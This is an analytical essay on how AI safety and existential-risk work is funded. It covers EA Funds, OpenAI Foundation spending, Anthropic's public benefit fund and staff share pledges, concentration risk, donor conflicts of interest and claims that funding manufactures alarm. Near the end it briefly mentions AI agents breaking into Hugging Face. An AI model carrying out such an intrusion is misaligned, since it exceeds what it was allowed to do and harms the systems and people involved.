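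Grants are usually between $10,000 and $150,000, and the fund doesn't expect to make any above about $1 million. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that large foundations seldom make grants that small. Someone with a safe job may be unwilling to spend months looking for money to start an organisation. A quick and reliable first grant shortens that search, so more people may try.

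The fund therefore acts early in the life of a project, but it mostly waits for applicants. EA Funds argues for this approach because a funder that starts from its own idea of what should exist will miss projects it never thought of. The Future Fund's open call attracted few founders from outside effective altruism, but this is only weak evidence against the argument because the call lasted three weeks. The Transformative AI Fund is a fairer test because it always accepts applications. It has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and how fast it replies.

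A donor who wants to cover more risks could give to the catastrophic-risk fund run by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022) lists war between great powers, nuclear war, AI, biological threats and dangers from other new technologies. The fund focuses especially on international stability, because a breakdown between major powers could make several of these risks worse. Its managers also help organisations plan new work and provide initial funding for some new groups, rather than only reviewing applications. Founders Pledge also set up a fund that invests donations until they are most needed, and a donor who can't decide when to spend could split their money between the two.

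Another project, grantmaking.ai, is building a public database of AI safety projects that need money, with comments from experienced reviewers. Its team planned a first round of $1 million with Manifund, in grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and wanted to make every application, review and decision public. If the round went well, they hoped to give away about $1 million a month. With public reviews, new donors would not each have to investigate the same group from scratch, though reviewers may be less frank when applicants can read their comments.

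In a call for proposals with Macroscopic Ventures that closed on 23 October 2026, the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, with a final decision within eight weeks. The foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) argues that these middle powers have influence through chip supply chains, diplomacy and skilled officials. The European Union's AI Act, for example, set the first binding rules aimed at the most advanced AI companies.

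Governments also pay for some safety research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that looks for mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, so even a government-run fund may rely partly on AI companies.

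### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it became a public benefit corporation (a company that must consider the public interest as well as profit) in 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares. Observer (2026) valued that stake at about $130 billion, which makes the foundation one of the world's largest charities. The foundation also appoints OpenAI's board.

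In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience, without saying how much each would get. Jacob Trefethen, who came from Coefficient Giving, runs the health programme, which includes research on Alzheimer's and on diseases with high death rates. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the AI resilience programme, which covers the safety of AI models, protection for young users, and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats. Some of this work could reduce existential risk, but protecting young users would not.

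In March 2026 the foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion that year on areas including life sciences, jobs and community programmes, with AI resilience still a core focus. At that rate it would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion, but $1 billion is more than 100 times the roughly $7.6 million the foundation gave away in 2024. The 2024 total included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley. If a tenth of the 2026 money went to catastrophic AI risks, that would be $100 million, far more than the smaller funds have to spend.

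### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced its own fund on 18 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company will commit 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the board did so after the first such rise, the fund's value would more than double, because the fund would hold 7% of a company worth one and a half times as much.

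Anthropic went public a month later, on 19 November, after a share sale that raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes as a record. At the offer price of $83, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting every share it might have to issue. At that valuation, the fund's 5% would be worth a little over $70 billion.

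It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the fund. UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report, wrote in *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* that the fund had received nearly 850 million shares. But the Associated Press, also writing after the listing, still called the 5% a plan.

Anthropic announced the fund without saying who would govern it, who could receive money or when payments would start, as Business Today pointed out. It also didn't disclose the baseline, but TechCrunch later reported that the baseline is the offer price, so the board could first add shares at about $124.50. The fund will be a company that Anthropic owns outright, which makes it easier to switch between donations to charities and direct payments to people. This also leaves Anthropic in control unless it chooses to share that control.

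The board that would decide on extra shares has some independence from investors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, elects four of the seven directors. The company's seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to elect the other three. Neither ordinary shareholders nor the public could therefore force the board to decide in their favor on the extra shares.

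The founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. They can withdraw these voluntary pledges, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. TechCrunch estimates that employees have also pledged about $23 billion and that the company may add about $53 billion. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff donate and one for each that newer staff donate.

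Those two sums and the fund, which TechCrunch valued at $80 billion using a share price of about $95, add up to TechCrunch's total of $156 billion, so the total seems to leave out the founders' pledge. But Anthropic's claim that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes includes the pledge.

Little of this is available yet. The founders can't sell their shares for up to a year after the listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Most other existing holders must wait up to 180 days, though employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. A year is a long delay for a donor who thinks advanced AI could arrive by 2030.

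The amounts are also uncertain. The shares first traded at $111.50 but were below $83 by the following Tuesday, so every pledge lost more than a quarter of its value in under a week. Anthropic has agreed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. If its revenue is lower than expected, the shares could fall much further.

### How much is for existential risk

Neither company has said how much of its money will go to reducing existential risk. The table compares the main promises with the smaller funds.

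| Source | Amount | Reserved for existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with at least $1 billion in 2026 | Part of AI resilience, with no sum given |
| Anthropic's fund | About $70 billion in shares | No sum given |
| Anthropic's founders | About $112 billion in shares | No sum given |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching | About $76 billion in shares | Employees choose |
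| Astralis call | About $10 million | Mostly |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million | Mostly |
| grantmaking.ai round | $1 million | All |

The only use Anthropic discusses in detail is helping workers who lose out because of AI, for which it had already committed $200 million. It keeps its safety research inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. This could be a reason for the fund to pay for safety work that no company would fund for profit, such as outside checks on AI companies or preparation for engineered pandemics, though the fund has no obligation to do so.

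Employees' donations may matter more than the official fund. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of their money will go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism. A tenth of the $76 billion would give AI safety $7.6 billion, though some employees will put shares into accounts that can hold the money for years before any charity receives it.

### What the field spends now

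The estimates of AI safety spending given earlier differ by roughly a factor of ten. Longview's figures imply about $150–170 million a year worldwide, while another estimate is $1–2 billion a year for the United States alone.

The number of people in the field gives a rough check on these estimates. If each of the roughly 1,100 AI safety researchers costs $200,000 a year, including overheads (an assumed figure), the total is $220 million, not far from Longview's estimate. At the same rate, the wider group of up to 10,000 people who work on AI risks of any kind would cost up to $2 billion. Both estimates could therefore be about right if the higher one includes safety staff at AI companies and work on less extreme risks. Anyone who promises to double spending on AI safety should say which total they mean.

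Existential-risk funding also covers problems other than AI. 80,000 Hours estimates that preventing engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year, much more than AI safety gets under the narrower definition.

Forecasts of future giving are far higher than any of these figures. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give to charity. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects about $40 billion. Both figures cover every kind of charity, and Berger's assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. If 1% of the lowest estimate went to AI safety, that would be $370 million a year, about twice what Longview's figures imply for the whole field today.

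People don't always give what they intend to. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by the KSL report, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

### Reliance on a few fortunes

When one donor pays for much of a field, its mistakes affect everyone in it. While Coefficient Giving was slow to back technical safety work, for example, a researcher it turned down had few other funders to approach. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. The Future Fund's collapse showed them the risk. Berger doesn't expect Coefficient Giving to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role" in future.

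More donors help less if all their wealth comes from the same industry. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't personally profit. A crash in AI shares could therefore hit Coefficient Giving, Anthropic's fund and thousands of employee donors at once. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

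One reason to hold these shares anyway is that they will probably be worth most when AI is advancing fastest, which is also when the danger may be greatest. Funding that depends on the share price suits quick purchases such as computing power but not salaries, because a research group that lays off staff after a crash can't easily rehire them when the market recovers. Safety groups could protect themselves by asking for several years of funding at once, in cash.

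### Funders who profit from the danger

A second complaint is that people who got rich by building a dangerous technology will choose who studies its dangers. The people who build AI and those who study its risks have long had ties. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first groups to study AI's risks, introduced DeepMind's founders to his group's main donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which is now Google's main AI laboratory.

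A donor with AI shares would lose money from a law that slowed AI down, so they might avoid funding people who campaign for one. Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts anywhere in the world. The rule stops the company from buying political influence through its charity, but also stops the fund from paying anyone to lobby for stricter safety laws.

Defenders can reply that the wealth will exist whether or not safety groups accept it, and that donors no longer get richer from shares they have promised to charity. This is a good argument for taking the money for most research, but a much weaker one when the research judges the donor's own company or a competitor. Redwood's investigation of OpenAI relied on a funder whose main donors had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. OpenAI's supporters could easily claim that this biased Redwood's findings, even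 if it didn't. Government money, or a pool whose donors have no say over grants, would be better for this kind of work.

Other critics object to giving a few rich people so much influence over which problems matter. When Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public instead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. That would spread the wealth much more widely, but hardly anyone would spend their share on preventing extinction, for the same reason that countries underpay for global public goods.

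The donors' philosophy has become a political problem too. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to the new wealth of Anthropic employees who are effective altruists. The Trump White House has sharply criticised the movement. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that a former White House official mocked a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, wrote that an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Health economists routinely make such comparisons, and no one can rank problems without them, but many people find them callous. A government that dislikes a fund's donors may ignore the research the fund pays for.

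### Too few people to give the money away

The field may soon have more money than it can use well. EA Funds says the field mainly lacks organisations that can hire people and run projects, because existing programmes train researchers but do much less to start the groups that would employ them. Grantmaking.ai emphasises a shortage of grantmakers, and says new donors struggle to find good projects because much of what experienced funders know is shared only in private conversations.

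The earlier figure of $370 million a year would be hard to spend. It would take more than 8,000 grants a year at the Long-Term Future Fund's average of $43,000, and the old fund made about 820 in nine years. Ten grants the size of Redwood's $36 million would also use up about that much, but few safety groups are large enough to spend such a grant. A funder in a hurry would be tempted to give more to organisations it already knew, as the Future Fund did with over half of its money.

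Global health can absorb new money more easily than AI safety can. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, can grow by finding more of them, and it is already arranging a larger supply of cheap phones so that more people can receive payments. AI safety can't expand this way, because nobody can turn money into new research results on demand.

EA Funds aims to spend small sums quickly now so that some of the new groups will be ready for large grants later. It cites Ransohoff's view that the next 12 to 18 months will strongly affect whether there are enough good projects to fund. The urgency seems right for founders and grantmakers, who need time to learn, but it is a weaker reason to give existing groups much more money immediately. EA Funds expects most of its early grants to achieve little or nothing, with a few successes making up for the rest.

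The grantmaking.ai team hopes that AI systems will soon gather information about projects and sort applications. This would save time on routine checks, but it wouldn't provide the founders that the field lacks.

### Whether the money manufactures alarm

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of what she sees as panic about AI, argues that funding from effective altruists produces fear of AI as well as responding to it. If research groups, training courses and campaigns all treat extinction as a serious possibility, their agreement may look like independent evidence even when one donor pays for them all.

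The field's structure partly supports this. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", shaped by a small community with its own website, vocabulary and philosophical views. They also note that some of the field's concerns may only come true in the future, so researchers get little feedback on whether they are right. 80,000 Hours, which ranks AI first, is also part of this community and has relied on Coefficient Giving's money.

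But the money can't explain all of the concern. Yudkowsky's group set out in 2000 to speed up the creation of artificial general intelligence. By 2005 its staff had come to believe that such a system might kill everyone, and the group changed direction, long before large donors took an interest. Companies with reason to reassure investors also warn about the danger. Anthropic said in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though this is weaker evidence because prospectuses describe remote dangers partly to avoid lawsuits. Charitable funding also played no part in the agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

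Weiss-Blatt could be right about where the alarm comes from and the risk could still be high. Tobacco companies and health charities both paid for research on smoking, and scientists had to look at the studies to learn which side was right. Her criticism does make surveys and expert endorsements less convincing when the same donors support most of the people involved. Funders could pay capable sceptics to look for errors in the case for AI risk, and promise in advance to publish whatever the sceptics find. Ten such researchers at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, about a fifth of the Astralis call.
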